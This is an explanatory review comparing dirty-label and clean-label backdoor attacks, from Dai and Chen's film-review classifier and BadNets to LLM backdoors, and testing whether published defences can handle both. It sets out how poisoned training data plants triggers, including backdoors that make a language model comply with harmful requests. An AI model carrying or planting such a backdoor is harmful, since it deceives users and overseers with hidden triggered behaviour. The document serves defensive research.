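# Do dirty-label and clean-label backdoors work the same way inside a model?

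## Dirty-label and clean-label backdoors, and the tools for looking inside a model

A backdoor is behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The trigger can be a rare word, a phrase, a writing style, or a patch or faint pattern in an image. Without the trigger, the model works as its owner expects, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. An attacker with access to a model's weights can edit them directly, but most research concerns data poisoning, in which the attacker adds a small number of altered examples to the training set and the model learns the backdoor during otherwise normal training.

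Researchers classify these attacks by how the poisoned examples are labelled, which they call the poisoning paradigm. Dirty-label attacks use poisoned examples with wrong labels, while clean-label attacks use correctly labelled ones. The distinction matters for defence because methods that remove one kind of backdoor often leave the other nearly intact. In *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?*, Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether this is due to flaws in the methods or to differences in how large language models (LLMs) encode the two kinds of backdoor.

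### One classifier, two kinds of poison

In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) planted a backdoor in a small recurrent network that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. The backdoor was meant to make negative reviews pass as positive when they contained a trigger, a harmless sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie last weekend". Dai and Chen inserted the trigger into negative reviews, changed the labels to positive and added the results to a training set of 10,000 reviews. At a poisoning rate of 1%, or about a hundred reviews, the trained model classified around 95% of triggered negative reviews as positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed within 2% of a clean model's.

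In a clean-label version of the same attack, the attacker adds the sentence about a 3D film to reviews that are already positive and leaves their labels unchanged, so every poisoned example is correctly labelled. The aim is still for the model to classify a negative review as positive when it contains the sentence.

Zeng and colleagues write the two poisoned sets side by side. Let $D$ be the clean training set of inputs $x_i$ with labels $y_i$, let $y_s$ be the source label (negative) and $y_t$ the target label (positive), and let $T(x)$ be the input $x$ with the trigger inserted. In slightly altered notation, the sets are

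$$D^{\text{dirty}} = \{(T(x_i),\, y_t) : (x_i, y_i) \in D,\ y_i = y_s\}$$

$$D^{\text{clean}} = \{(T(x_i),\, y_i) : (x_i, y_i) \in D,\ y_i = y_t\}$$

An attacker needs only a small part of either set. Every input in both sets contains the trigger and has the label $y_t$. The sets differ only in the content around the trigger, which comes from the source class in a dirty-label attack and from the target class in a clean-label one. For tasks other than classification, $y_s$ and $y_t$ can stand for behaviours, such as refusing a harmful request and complying with it.

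### Measuring a backdoor

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's output. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, define it for a trained model $f$ as

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_t \mid y \neq y_t\right]$$

where $y$ is the true label. The condition after the bar does real work. A triggered positive review that comes out positive is no evidence of a backdoor, so it should not count. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, leave the condition out of their shorter formula. Read literally, that formula would credit an accurate, unpoisoned two-class model with an ASR of about 50% on balanced data. Even with the condition in place, the natural floor is a little above zero: a clean model that misreads 4% of negative reviews has an ASR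 of roughly 4% when the trigger does nothing at all.

Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, $\Pr[f(x) = y]$. An attacker wants both numbers to be high, because the first routine test would reveal a backdoor that lowered clean accuracy.

ASR counts only final answers. A finer measure uses the scores behind them. Before it settles on a label, a classifier gives every label a score called a logit, written $\ell$, and the logit margin is the score of the target label minus the score of the original one:

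$$g = \ell_{y_t} - \ell_{y_s}$$

With two labels, the odds that the model assigns to the target are $e^g$. A margin of −3 means odds of about 20 to 1 against "positive", and a margin of +4 means about 55 to 1 in favour. A trigger that moved the margin from −3 to −1 would leave the ASR unchanged, even though the backdoor would already be partly shifting the model towards the target.

### Why the training signals differ

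Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the labelled answer a low probability. For an example labelled $y_t$ in a two-label task, the usual loss is $L = -\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the target. Its slope with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g} = -(1 - p_t)$$

The push towards the target label is therefore strong when the model gives that label a low probability, and it weakens as that probability rises. Suppose the model has already learned to classify reviews by sentiment. A scathing review labelled positive might get a $p_t$ of 0.02, which makes the push 0.98. A warm review labelled positive might get a $p_t$ of 0.98, which makes the push 0.02, about a fiftieth as much.

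The two pushes also act in different places. The ordinary words in the scathing review don't help the network predict its wrong label, because thousands of similar reviews without the trigger are labelled negative. A large network could in principle memorise each mislabelled review separately, but the trigger sentence is the only cue that all of them share and the correctly labelled reviews lack. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, write that the network has "no other way" to tell the two groups apart.

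In the warm review, the trigger competes with every word of praise as a predictor of the label. It still picks up some weight because it occurs alongside the label "positive", especially early in training, when the model's predictions are still uncertain. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks*, an earlier draft of their paper, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry reasoned that a trigger present in only a small fraction of the images would be weakly tied to the label, because the images contain enough information without it.

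Clean-label backdoors have a second handicap at test time, when the trigger appears in a negative review. Unlike dirty-label training data, clean-label training data never pairs the trigger with negative content. No training example required the trigger to outweigh a whole review's worth of contrary evidence, but at test time it has to.

### Harder to plant, harder to spot

Turner and colleagues tested how much a backdoor attack depends on wrong labels, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes. The dirty-label attack worked with about 75 poisoned images. When they restricted the same attack to correctly labelled images, its attack success rate (ASR) exceeded 50% for only one of the ten possible target classes, even with 1,250 poisoned images, a quarter of the target class.

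Turner and colleagues also tested whether correctly labelled images teach the trigger better when their content is hard to classify, as expected if ordinary content keeps the model from learning the trigger. These images did teach it better, and with 75 of them the ASR passed 50% for half of the classes. In a related run, the researchers removed the trigger from the poisoned training images and found that the model's loss on them stayed high throughout training, so it had been relying heavily on the trigger. This complicates any comparison between the paradigms, because "clean-label" describes the labels, but the training signal also depends on how easy the rest of the example is to classify.

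The poisoned share of the target class can also be too large. Barni and colleagues want the trigger to be sufficient for the model to predict the target class, but not necessary. When Turner and colleagues put the trigger on every training image in the target class, the model misclassified the entire class when the trigger was absent. Below that extreme, poisoning more images generally makes the attack more successful. In Barni and colleagues' tests on handwritten digits, poisoning 20% of the images of the digit 4 gave an ASR of 23%, and poisoning 40% gave 69%. For the digit 9, the same shares gave 67% and 91%. Accuracy on digits without the trigger stayed above 97%.

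These percentages are shares of a single class, whereas papers on dirty-label attacks often quote the share of the whole training set. In a balanced ten-class task, 20% of one class is 2% of the training set, so confusing the two makes a clean-label attack seem to need ten times as much poisoned data as it does. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) calls the share of the whole set the poisoning ratio and the share of one class the class poisoning ratio.

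Results on text vary more. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) ran plain clean-label versions of four known attacks on three datasets and four models, with poison in 2% of the training examples. The ASR averaged 42.2% over the 48 combinations and ranged from 0 to 100%. Six runs had an ASR of 0, but all six look like failed training runs, so they are weak evidence about clean labels. One of those models had an accuracy of 49.9% on a two-way task, and the other five all had an accuracy of exactly 86.0%, which suggests that they gave the same answer to every input. Without those six runs, the average ASR would be about 48%.

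Clean-label backdoors are harder to plant on average, but the difference varies from case to case and can almost disappear with larger models. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned three language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews. With no defence in place, their clean-label backdoors reached an ASR of 91.8% to 100%, compared with 99.8% to 100% for dirty-label ones. Kirci and Gursoy used the same dataset with much smaller models and different training settings, so it is unclear what caused the difference between the two studies' results.

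Clean labels help the attacker hide the poisoned examples. Kirci and Gursoy give the example of a tweet full of hate speech labeled "no hate speech", which anyone who reads the training data might question. Turner and colleagues showed that dirty-label poison can be easy to find. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and used it to score a training set of 50,000, of which 100 were dirty-label poison. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones, while a random sample of 300 would contain fewer than one on average.

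Correct labels defeat this check because neither a person nor a trusted classifier finds a mismatch. But a careful reader of the film reviews could still notice the same stray sentence repeated, and Turner and colleagues concede that a filter may pick out their images as outliers, even if a person who then looks at them sees nothing wrong with the labels.

### From street signs to language models

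Guo and colleagues date the first backdoors in deep neural networks to 2017. Some of the best known are in *BadNets*, where Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model. They used dirty-label poisoning to make a street-sign detector classify stop signs with a small sticker as speed-limit signs. Across three sticker designs, the attack worked on 90% to 94% of stop signs, while average accuracy on unaltered signs was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for the clean detector. When they photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

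*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) brought the term "clean-label" into neural-network poisoning the next year. Its attack has no trigger and makes the model misclassify one test image that the attacker has chosen in advance, so it is a forerunner of clean-label backdoors and not an example of one. The paper did establish that correct labels are attractive because the attacker needs no control over the labelling. Someone could leave poisoned images on the web and wait for a data-collection program to pick them up. Turner and colleagues' draft (2018) and Barni and colleagues' paper (2019) combined correct labels with a reusable trigger.

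Dai and Chen's work on film reviews was an early step in extending backdoor attacks from images to text. Later text attacks used rare words, a fixed sentence structure or a biblical style as the trigger. Most of them began as dirty-label attacks, and other researchers later built clean-label versions. Research has since moved to large language models, where a backdoor can also change how the model behaves, for instance by making it carry out a request it would otherwise refuse.

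### The residual stream and sparse autoencoders

In a late layer of a backdoored street-sign detector, Gu and colleagues had already found three groups of neurons that were active if and only if the sticker was in the picture. In language models, researchers often look for such traces in the residual stream.

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. Every layer reads this vector and adds the result of its computation back in. The running total is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into logits, one for each token it could produce next, including "positive" and "negative". Anything that shifts the logit margin has to pass through the residual stream, so the stream is a natural place to look for a backdoor.

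Interpreting its contents is harder. A single coordinate of the vector often plays a part in several unrelated concepts, a property known as polysemanticity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that tries to untangle them by rewriting the vector as a few active features out of many thousands. It has two halves, an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}(r - b_{\text{pre}})\right)$$

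$$\hat{r} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

Here $r$ is the residual vector, which has $d$ entries, and $z$ is a list of $m$ feature activations, where $m$ is much larger than $d$. The matrices $W_{\text{enc}}$ and $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the encoder and decoder weights, $b_{\text{pre}}$ is an offset, and the function $\sigma$ sets most entries of $z$ to zero. Training keeps the reconstruction $\hat{r}$ close to $r$ while allowing only a few entries of $z$ to be active on any one input.

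Each entry $z_i$ gives the strength of one feature on the current input, and the matching part of $W_{\text{dec}}$ gives that feature's direction in the residual stream. Zeng and colleagues used an autoencoder with 131,000 features for one of their models. On a film review, one might hope to find separate features for praise, disappointment and, in a poisoned model, the trigger sentence, but training rewards only accurate and sparse reconstruction. Researchers dispute how closely the resulting features match the units the model computes with. The reconstruction is also inexact, and the leftover part, $r - \hat{r}$, can carry information that no feature captures.

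## Two explanations for the failure of unified defences, and what each predicts

A unified defence would be a single method, based on a single assumption about backdoors, that works against both dirty-label and clean-label attacks. Zeng and colleagues tested four existing defences on language models and found none that worked against both. One possible explanation is methodological: the designers of these defences assumed too much about what a backdoor looks like, or tested their methods too narrowly, and a better method could handle both kinds of attack. The other is structural: models encode the two kinds of backdoor differently, so little of what a method targets in one kind is present in the other. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the cause is structural.

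Whether they are right depends on what "encode differently" means. Two backdoors can be alike in some respects and unlike in others.

### Levels of sameness

If two copies of the film-review classifier, one with dirty-label poison and one with clean-label poison, both had an ASR near 100%, they would have the same backdoor behaviour, but we could infer little from this about what happens inside them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a string of bits contained an odd or even number of ones. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer in each network, the researchers copied a group's activations from a run on one string into a run on another and checked whether the output changed to match. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one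 needed four.

He and colleagues found similar variation among language models that differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. If two models with the same poison can differ internally, a difference between one dirty-label model and one clean-label model is weak evidence that the two backdoors work differently, unless it exceeds the difference between two dirty-label models.

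Backdoors can also rely on the same kind of direction but differ in the layers that process it. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied dirty-label attacks on image models. For each model, they found a single direction by averaging the change in activations that the trigger caused, then edited the weights so that the model could no longer write along it. Across 33 models, the average ASR fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, so nearly all the backdoors relied on such a direction. But when they added the direction to clean images, backdoors with a fixed trigger pattern responded from the earliest layers, while those whose trigger varied from image to image responded less fully there. All of these attacks used wrong labels, so the trigger alone can change where a model processes a backdoor.

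Whether two backdoors use the same features is a stricter test. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) examined language models with two harmless backdoors, one that switches the output from English to French and another that switches it to German. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that respond reliably to each trigger. In a model with 1 billion parameters, the two triggers shared no such features in any of the ten layers that allowed a comparison. In a model with 8 billion, they shared some in 13 of 27 layers. The researchers also describe the features by role: some detect the trigger, some carry its signal forward and some track the language of the output. They expect these roles to carry over to other backdoors more readily than particular features or layers.

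Two backdoors could use the same features but connect them in different circuits, meaning patterns of cause and effect among a model's components. Feature analysis may miss this difference because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out, it describes activations in isolation. A behaviour can also have more than one correct circuit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports an exhaustive search of very small networks, which found several circuits that could each reproduce the same behaviour. Two research teams could therefore find different circuits in a single model and both be right.

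Models can also learn different backdoors in similar ways. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), training loss fell faster on poisoned images than on clean ones for all nine attacks tested, including clean-label attacks. This similarity doesn't show what the models learned.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) argues that no single level of description is the true mechanism, and that the most important level depends on the researcher's purpose. For a defender, that level is the one at which the defence acts. A defence that deletes a direction can work on both kinds of backdoor only if they share that direction. A defence that filters out quickly learned examples can work even if they don't, as long as the model learns both at the same speed.

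### Kind and degree

The structural explanation also has a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, clean-label backdoors rely on a type of feature that dirty-label backdoors never use; in the weak form, both use the same types in different proportions. Zeng and colleagues' evidence supports the weak form, since they sorted features into four types and found all four in both paradigms.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show how one might measure whether two models work in partly the same way. They built transformers by hand, using six different procedures to check whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the procedures sorted the list, and two counted its entries. Sun and Toneva then scored the similarity of the models' internal representations from 0 to 1, where a high score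 means that the representations show no sign of different procedures. Different sorting designs scored 0.43 with each other on average, but only 0.01 with the counting designs.

Thresholds can make a difference in degree look like a difference in kind. He and colleagues followed one language model through the second half of its training and counted how many attention heads (components that move information between tokens) it needed to pass a fixed threshold. The count went from two to three and back to two while accuracy barely changed. Sorting features into types also relies on thresholds, so a small change in activation can change a feature's type.

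If dirty-label and clean-label backdoors differ only in degree, a defender might cover both by adjusting the strength or breadth of one method. If they differ in kind, the defender needs either two methods or one that acts at a level where the backdoors are still alike.

### Four tests

The two explanations lead to different expectations about experiments that researchers can run.

| Test | Methodological explanation | Structural explanation |
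|---|---|---|
| Apply one intervention, with the same targets and settings, to both paradigms | It removes both kinds of backdoor | It removes one kind and leaves much of the other |
| Take a direction or feature set from one paradigm and try it on the other | It works about as well as on another backdoor of its own paradigm | It works clearly worse than on another backdoor of its own paradigm |
| Compare feature types after matching attack strength | The proportions become similar | The proportions stay apart |
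| Relax the assumption behind a defence | It begins to work on the other paradigm at little cost to its original one | It gains little, or gains on one paradigm by losing on the other |

The phrase "same targets" matters in the first test because a method that picks out suspicious features separately in each model, as Zeng and colleagues' intervention does, could succeed on both paradigms even if the features had nothing in common. That result would show that a unified defence is possible, but not that the encodings are the same.

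Transfer needs a baseline, as He and colleagues' networks illustrate. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) show how much transfer can vary. They used three backdoors to find a set of features, then suppressed those features in models with other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced the ASR by 96% for a sentiment backdoor planted by fine-tuning, but by only 42% for one planted by editing the weights directly. The study did not compare labelling schemes, so a gap of that size between dirty-label and clean-label models would not by itself suggest that the labels caused it.

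Attack strength is a confounder because clean-label backdoors tend to be weaker for the same amount of poison. It is better to match backdoors on logit margin than on ASR, since two backdoors with an ASR of 100% can still have different margins. A decisive study would change only the labelling.

### Both explanations can be true

A defence's assumption is too narrow only if some backdoor violates it, and a backdoor may do so because the model really does encode it differently. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, a nine-token Latin phrase makes a model switch from English to French, but in the middle layers the trigger's signal travels separately from the model's ordinary processing of language. A defence that searched those layers for signs of French would miss it. Both explanations would then be accurate, because the defence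 looked for the wrong thing and the model encoded the signal in an unexpected place.

Researchers still disagree about whether any assumption holds for both dirty-label and clean-label backdoors and is specific enough that a defence based on it would leave normal behaviour unchanged. If such an assumption exists, differences in encoding explain why current defences fail but do not rule out a unified defence.

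### Why every defence needs an assumption

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no defence can avoid this problem by assuming nothing. They pasted computer-generated hats onto photographs of cats in ImageNet, a large set of labelled images, and left the labels unchanged. Models trained on the result were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared on something else. This was a clean-label backdoor, yet the altered images were all plausible, correctly labelled pictures of cats in hats.

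The argument also applies when there is no attacker. Khaddaj and colleagues point out that adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can change a model's answer to "tennis ball", and that adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images that don't show deer makes models more likely to answer "deer". The tennis ball is a weak example, since the altered picture does contain one, but the antlers behave just as a planted trigger would. The difference is who put the pattern there and why, and the data do not record that. A detector that caught every possible trigger would therefore also flag ordinary features.

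Other work supports this. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports that models trained on clean data contain natural counterparts of most planted backdoors. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024), Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues prove that universal detection is impossible without knowledge of the attacker, except when the data can take very few values. They add that detection can still work in specific scenarios.

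Khaddaj and colleagues identified the assumptions behind existing defences. Some designers assume that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the model, and others that the trigger is small. One defence rests on the assumption that poisoned examples do not help the model classify clean ones. That is reasonable for dirty-label poison, but clean-label poison can be good training data apart from the trigger. In Khaddaj and colleagues' tests, this defence restored accuracy on triggered images to 85% or 86% for all four dirty-label attacks, but to only 71% for the heavier of two plain clean-label attacks. Accuracy reached 86% for two other clean-label attacks, which used images altered to make them hard to classify. Correct labels alone therefore did not defeat the defence, and what the model learned from the poisoned examples probably mattered more.

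For their own defence, Khaddaj and colleagues chose an assumption tied to the attack's success: the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be a model's average margin in favour of the given label, on examples with feature $\phi$, when $k$ other examples with that feature are in its training data. The strength of the feature is the gain from adding one more:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

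If the attacker plants $p$ examples, these gains add up to the whole effect of the poison:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{p-1} s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(p) - g_\phi(0)$$

A backdoor that takes the model from failure to success on these examples must therefore have high strength at some $k$. If another feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted one. This argument is weaker for clean-label poison, because the content of those examples already supports their label, so $g_\phi(0)$ may be fairly high.

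The assumption nevertheless held for both types of attack in most of the tests. Khaddaj and colleagues ran four dirty-label and four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. To estimate feature strength, they trained 100,000 small models per attack, each on a random half of the data. In seven of the eight cases, the estimates ranked a poisoned example above a clean one at least 97% of the time. The exception was a dirty-label attack, at 61%, and the sampling method caused the failure. Half of the data still contained so many poisoned images that adding more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. When the researchers trained on 30% of the data instead, the estimates ranked the poisoned example higher 99% of the time.

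Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining gave between 83% and 85% accuracy on triggered images for all eight attacks, and lowered clean accuracy by about 2 to 3 percentage points. One assumption can therefore cover both dirty-label and clean-label attacks, at least in small image classifiers. This does not conflict with the impossibility arguments, because they concern every conceivable trigger, and defending against both kinds of attack is a much narrower task.

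They do imply that a unified defence must rest on some property that both kinds of backdoor have and most ordinary features lack. One candidate is the strength of the trigger. Another is absence from a trusted clean model. A defender who has such a model can look for what the suspect training changed, and a natural feature such as the antlers should appear in both models.

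## Defences tested on both kinds of attack

Zeng and colleagues applied four published defences to both kinds of backdoor in language models. BEEAR and CROW worked well only on dirty-label backdoors, RepGuard worked well only on clean-label ones, and DeCE worked moderately on both. Much of the case for the structural explanation starts from these results, but how much we can infer from them depends on what each defence does and whether the results are reliable.

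### BEEAR: looking for the trigger's effect

A trigger can be almost any string of text, so a defender has little hope of finding it by searching through possible inputs. In *BEEAR*, Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2024) proposed searching for its effect inside the model instead. (This is not the team that ran the cross-test.) They compared activations with and without the trigger in the ninth of 32 layers of six backdoored language models. Within each model, the trigger moved the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the rest of the prompt contained. They therefore assumed that a trigger acts much like a fixed vector, $\delta$, added to the activations.

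The defender supplies $N$ harmful requests $x_i$. Each comes with a safe response $y_i^{s}$, such as a refusal, and an unwanted response $y_i^{h}$, which can be as short as the word "Sure". Let $F_\theta(x, \delta)$ be the output of a model with weights $\theta$ when $\delta$ is added to its activations, and let $L$ be the usual training loss. BEEAR first looks for the one vector that best produces the unwanted responses across all the requests:

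$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[L(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{h}) - L(F_\theta(x_i,\delta),\, y_i^{s})\right]$$

It then leaves this vector in place and adjusts the weights until the model gives the safe responses anyway. A second term, over $M$ ordinary prompts $x_j$ with good answers $y_j$, preserves the model's general ability:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(F_\theta(x_i,\delta^*),\, y_i^{s}) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} L(F_\theta(x_j),\, y_j)\right]$$

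The two steps alternate until the model's score on a test of helpfulness settles.

Zeng, Sun and colleagues tried this on eight backdoored models. The ASR started between 47% and 99% and fell below 10% in all of them, with no loss of helpfulness. The 47% is a rough figure because it represents 8 out of 17 coding tasks. All eight backdoors were trained by linking the trigger to unsafe output, which is the counterpart of a wrong label. The main limitation is that the defender must know what sort of behaviour to look for. Someone who guards against harmful answers in general might miss a backdoor that inserts a particular web address.

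### CROW: smoothing the path between layers

Min, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *CROW*, observe that activations change gradually from one layer to the next in a clean model, but that the trigger causes abrupt changes in a backdoored one. They suspect that the backdoored model overfits to a few poisoned examples, which makes its internal representations inconsistent. To check, they ran a clean and a backdoored model on clean and triggered inputs, for one kind of attack and two target behaviours. The backdoored model showed marked disruptions in its early and middle layers, while the clean model stayed stable.

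Their measure of inconsistency uses the cosine similarity between successive activation vectors, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. If $H_t^{(l)}$ is the vector for token $t$ after layer $l$, in a text of $T$ tokens and a model of $N$ layers, then

$$L_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{l=2}^{N}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\cos\left(H_t^{(l)}, H_t^{(l-1)}\right)\right)$$

The defender has no triggered inputs, so CROW makes a substitute. It takes a clean text and nudges the vectors that represent its tokens, $H^{(0)}$, in the direction that increases the inconsistency:

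$$H_{\text{adv}}^{(0)} = H^{(0)} + \epsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_{H^{(0)}} L_{\text{cons}}\right)$$

It then fine-tunes the model to minimise $L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$, where $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the ordinary language-modelling loss on the clean text, $L_{\text{cons}}^{\text{adv}}$ is the inconsistency that remains under the nudge, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them.

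The reasoning is that a small disturbance at the input can grow as it passes through the model. If each of 32 layers enlarged it by 10%, it would end up about 21 times as large. The trigger could not build up a large effect if no layer enlarged the disturbance. This heuristic can fail, because a layer that changes the training texts only slightly could still amplify a trigger absent from the fine-tuning data.

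CROW uses 100 clean examples and takes less than four minutes on one graphics processor. Min and colleagues tested it on three chat models, each with five attacks aimed at biased sentiment and five aimed at unwarranted refusals. The average ASR for each set of five was between 33% and 92% before CROW and between 0.5% and 7% after it. The highest ASR that remained for any single attack was 25%, down from 82%. The choice of $\alpha$ made a large difference in at least one case, where raising it by one from the original setting cut the ASR from 19.6% to under 3%.

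### RepGuard and DeCE

Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RepGuard*, treat a backdoor as a shortcut, a set of features that predict the attacker's output without reflecting what the text means. RepGuard finds suspicious features by measuring how consistent they are locally and how far they deviate from sample to sample. An adaptive mask then splits the model's hidden representations into one space for the suspicious features and another for the useful ones. Training combines several objectives to remove the shortcut while preserving the model's ability at the task. The method relies on the assumption that backdoor features are abnormal and that a mask can separate them from useful ones. Across four types of attack on two tasks (unwarranted refusals and compliance with harmful requests), it cut the ASR by nearly 80% on average.

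*Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduces deceptive cross-entropy (DeCE), a changed loss for training models to write code. The ordinary loss, $-\log p$, grows without limit as the probability $p$ of the labelled answer approaches zero, so examples whose labelled answers the model gives a very low probability can have an outsized influence on training. DeCE limits that influence, on the assumption that a model acquires a backdoor by overfitting to the trigger. In one comparison on three coding tasks, DeCE reduced ASRs of 18%, 36% and 91% to zero. Only a defender who controls the training can use DeCE, whereas BEEAR and CROW repair a finished model.

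### The cross-test

Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, all instruction-following models, on three datasets: SST-2 (the film-review sentences from earlier), AG News (news items sorted by topic) and LLM-LAT (safety-related requests). The trigger was a rare word, a natural phrase or a style of sentence. Combining each dataset and trigger with both kinds of attack gives 18 backdoors per model. The table gives the average ASR, in per cent, after each defence.

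| Defence | Llama, dirty | Llama, clean | Gemma, dirty | Gemma, clean | Qwen, dirty | Qwen, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | 17.3 | 90.2 | 13.9 | 88.3 | 10.6 | 85.8 |
| CROW | 15.6 | 90.6 | 13.3 | 89.1 | 10.1 | 86.3 |
| RepGuard | 91.7 | 30.6 | 89.6 | 26.8 | 87.0 | 22.4 |
| DeCE | 59.9 | 63.3 | 56.4 | 60.9 | 51.8 | 57.5 |

Each figure is the mean of nine individual scores. (Several of the averages that Zeng and colleagues quote for Gemma and Qwen are up to about two points lower than their own scores imply.)

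RepGuard's results matter most for the structural explanation. With only BEEAR and CROW as evidence, clean-label backdoors might simply be harder to remove, and a stronger version of either defence might succeed. But RepGuard works better on clean-label backdoors than on dirty-label ones, so no single scale of difficulty can explain all the results. The two kinds of backdoor, or the ways the researchers planted them, must differ in a way that suits one defence and not another.

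### Undefended rates that do not match

The cross-test's baseline has a problem, because the tables for Llama, Gemma and Qwen list the same 18 undefended ASRs to the decimal place. Three separately fine-tuned models would not produce identical rates. Zeng and colleagues give different undefended rates for each model when they report on their own defence, which resets suspicious features and lowers the ASR for both paradigms. In those results, the dirty-label backdoor with a rare word on LLM-LAT has an undefended ASR of 61.2% in Llama and 80.1% in Qwen, while the cross-test lists 82.4% for both.

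The shared figures seem to come from Gemma. On AG News and SST-2 they match Gemma's rates exactly. On LLM-LAT they look like Gemma's rates with the two attack types swapped, because 82.4%, 98.2% and 100% appear under "dirty-label" in the cross-test and under "clean-label" in the later results. Gemma's rates are also inconsistent between tables, with one dirty-label backdoor's undefended ASR given as 93.8% in one and 73.8% in another.

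Eight of Llama's 72 defended scores are higher than its own undefended scores. The largest gaps are with RepGuard on LLM-LAT, where one dirty-label backdoor has an ASR of 61.2% without the defence and 80.4% with it, and another has 64.5% and 84.1%. A defence can strengthen a backdoor, as when ordinary fine-tuning on clean data raised one ASR from 92.3% to 99.5% in Min and colleagues' tests. But a rise of about 20 points would be surprising, and Zeng and colleagues do not comment on it. They may have used different sets of backdoored models for the two experiments, or copied the figures incorrectly.

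The defended scores are also more regular than scores from separate training runs usually are. For 69 of the 72 combinations of defence, dataset, trigger and paradigm, the ASR is highest in Llama, lower in Gemma and lowest in Qwen. This order holds even for dirty-label backdoors on LLM-LAT, where Llama's undefended rates are the lowest of the three.

The main pattern holds when the defended scores are compared with Llama's own undefended rates, which average 90.5% for dirty-label backdoors and 92.6% for clean-label ones. BEEAR and CROW lower the clean-label ASR by about two points, and RepGuard leaves the dirty-label ASR about one point higher. If the defended scores are right, each of these defences does almost nothing against one kind of backdoor. The errors in the original baseline are a reason to want an independent replication before relying on the defended scores, but none has appeared.

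A replication should also report the poisoning rates, the settings of the four defences and the clean accuracy that remained after each one, which Zeng and colleagues do not give. Settings matter for CROW, as the effect of $\alpha$ shows, and a value tuned on dirty-label backdoors may be wrong for clean-label ones. BEEAR's designers built it to stop unsafe answers, so anyone who uses it on a sentiment classifier has to decide what counts as an unwanted response to a film review, and the result may depend on that choice.

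### Agreement with the defences' own papers

BEEAR and CROW did almost as well against dirty-label attacks as in their designers' own tests. Their cross-test averages of 10% to 17% are somewhat worse, but the models, triggers and tasks were different.

RepGuard's results in the cross-test are harder to reconcile with its original ones. Researchers usually plant backdoors for refusal and jailbreak tasks by pairing triggered requests with responses the attacker chose, which corresponds to dirty-label poisoning. If Niu and colleagues did the same, their reduction of nearly 80% is a dirty-label result. The cross-test's closest match to those tasks is the LLM-LAT dataset, where RepGuard cut the dirty-label ASR by only 10% to 17% relative to the shared baseline. It cut the clean-label ASR on the same dataset by 68% to 76%, which is much closer to the original result. Unfamiliarity with RepGuard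 probably doesn't explain the difference, because two of the cross-test's authors also worked on it.

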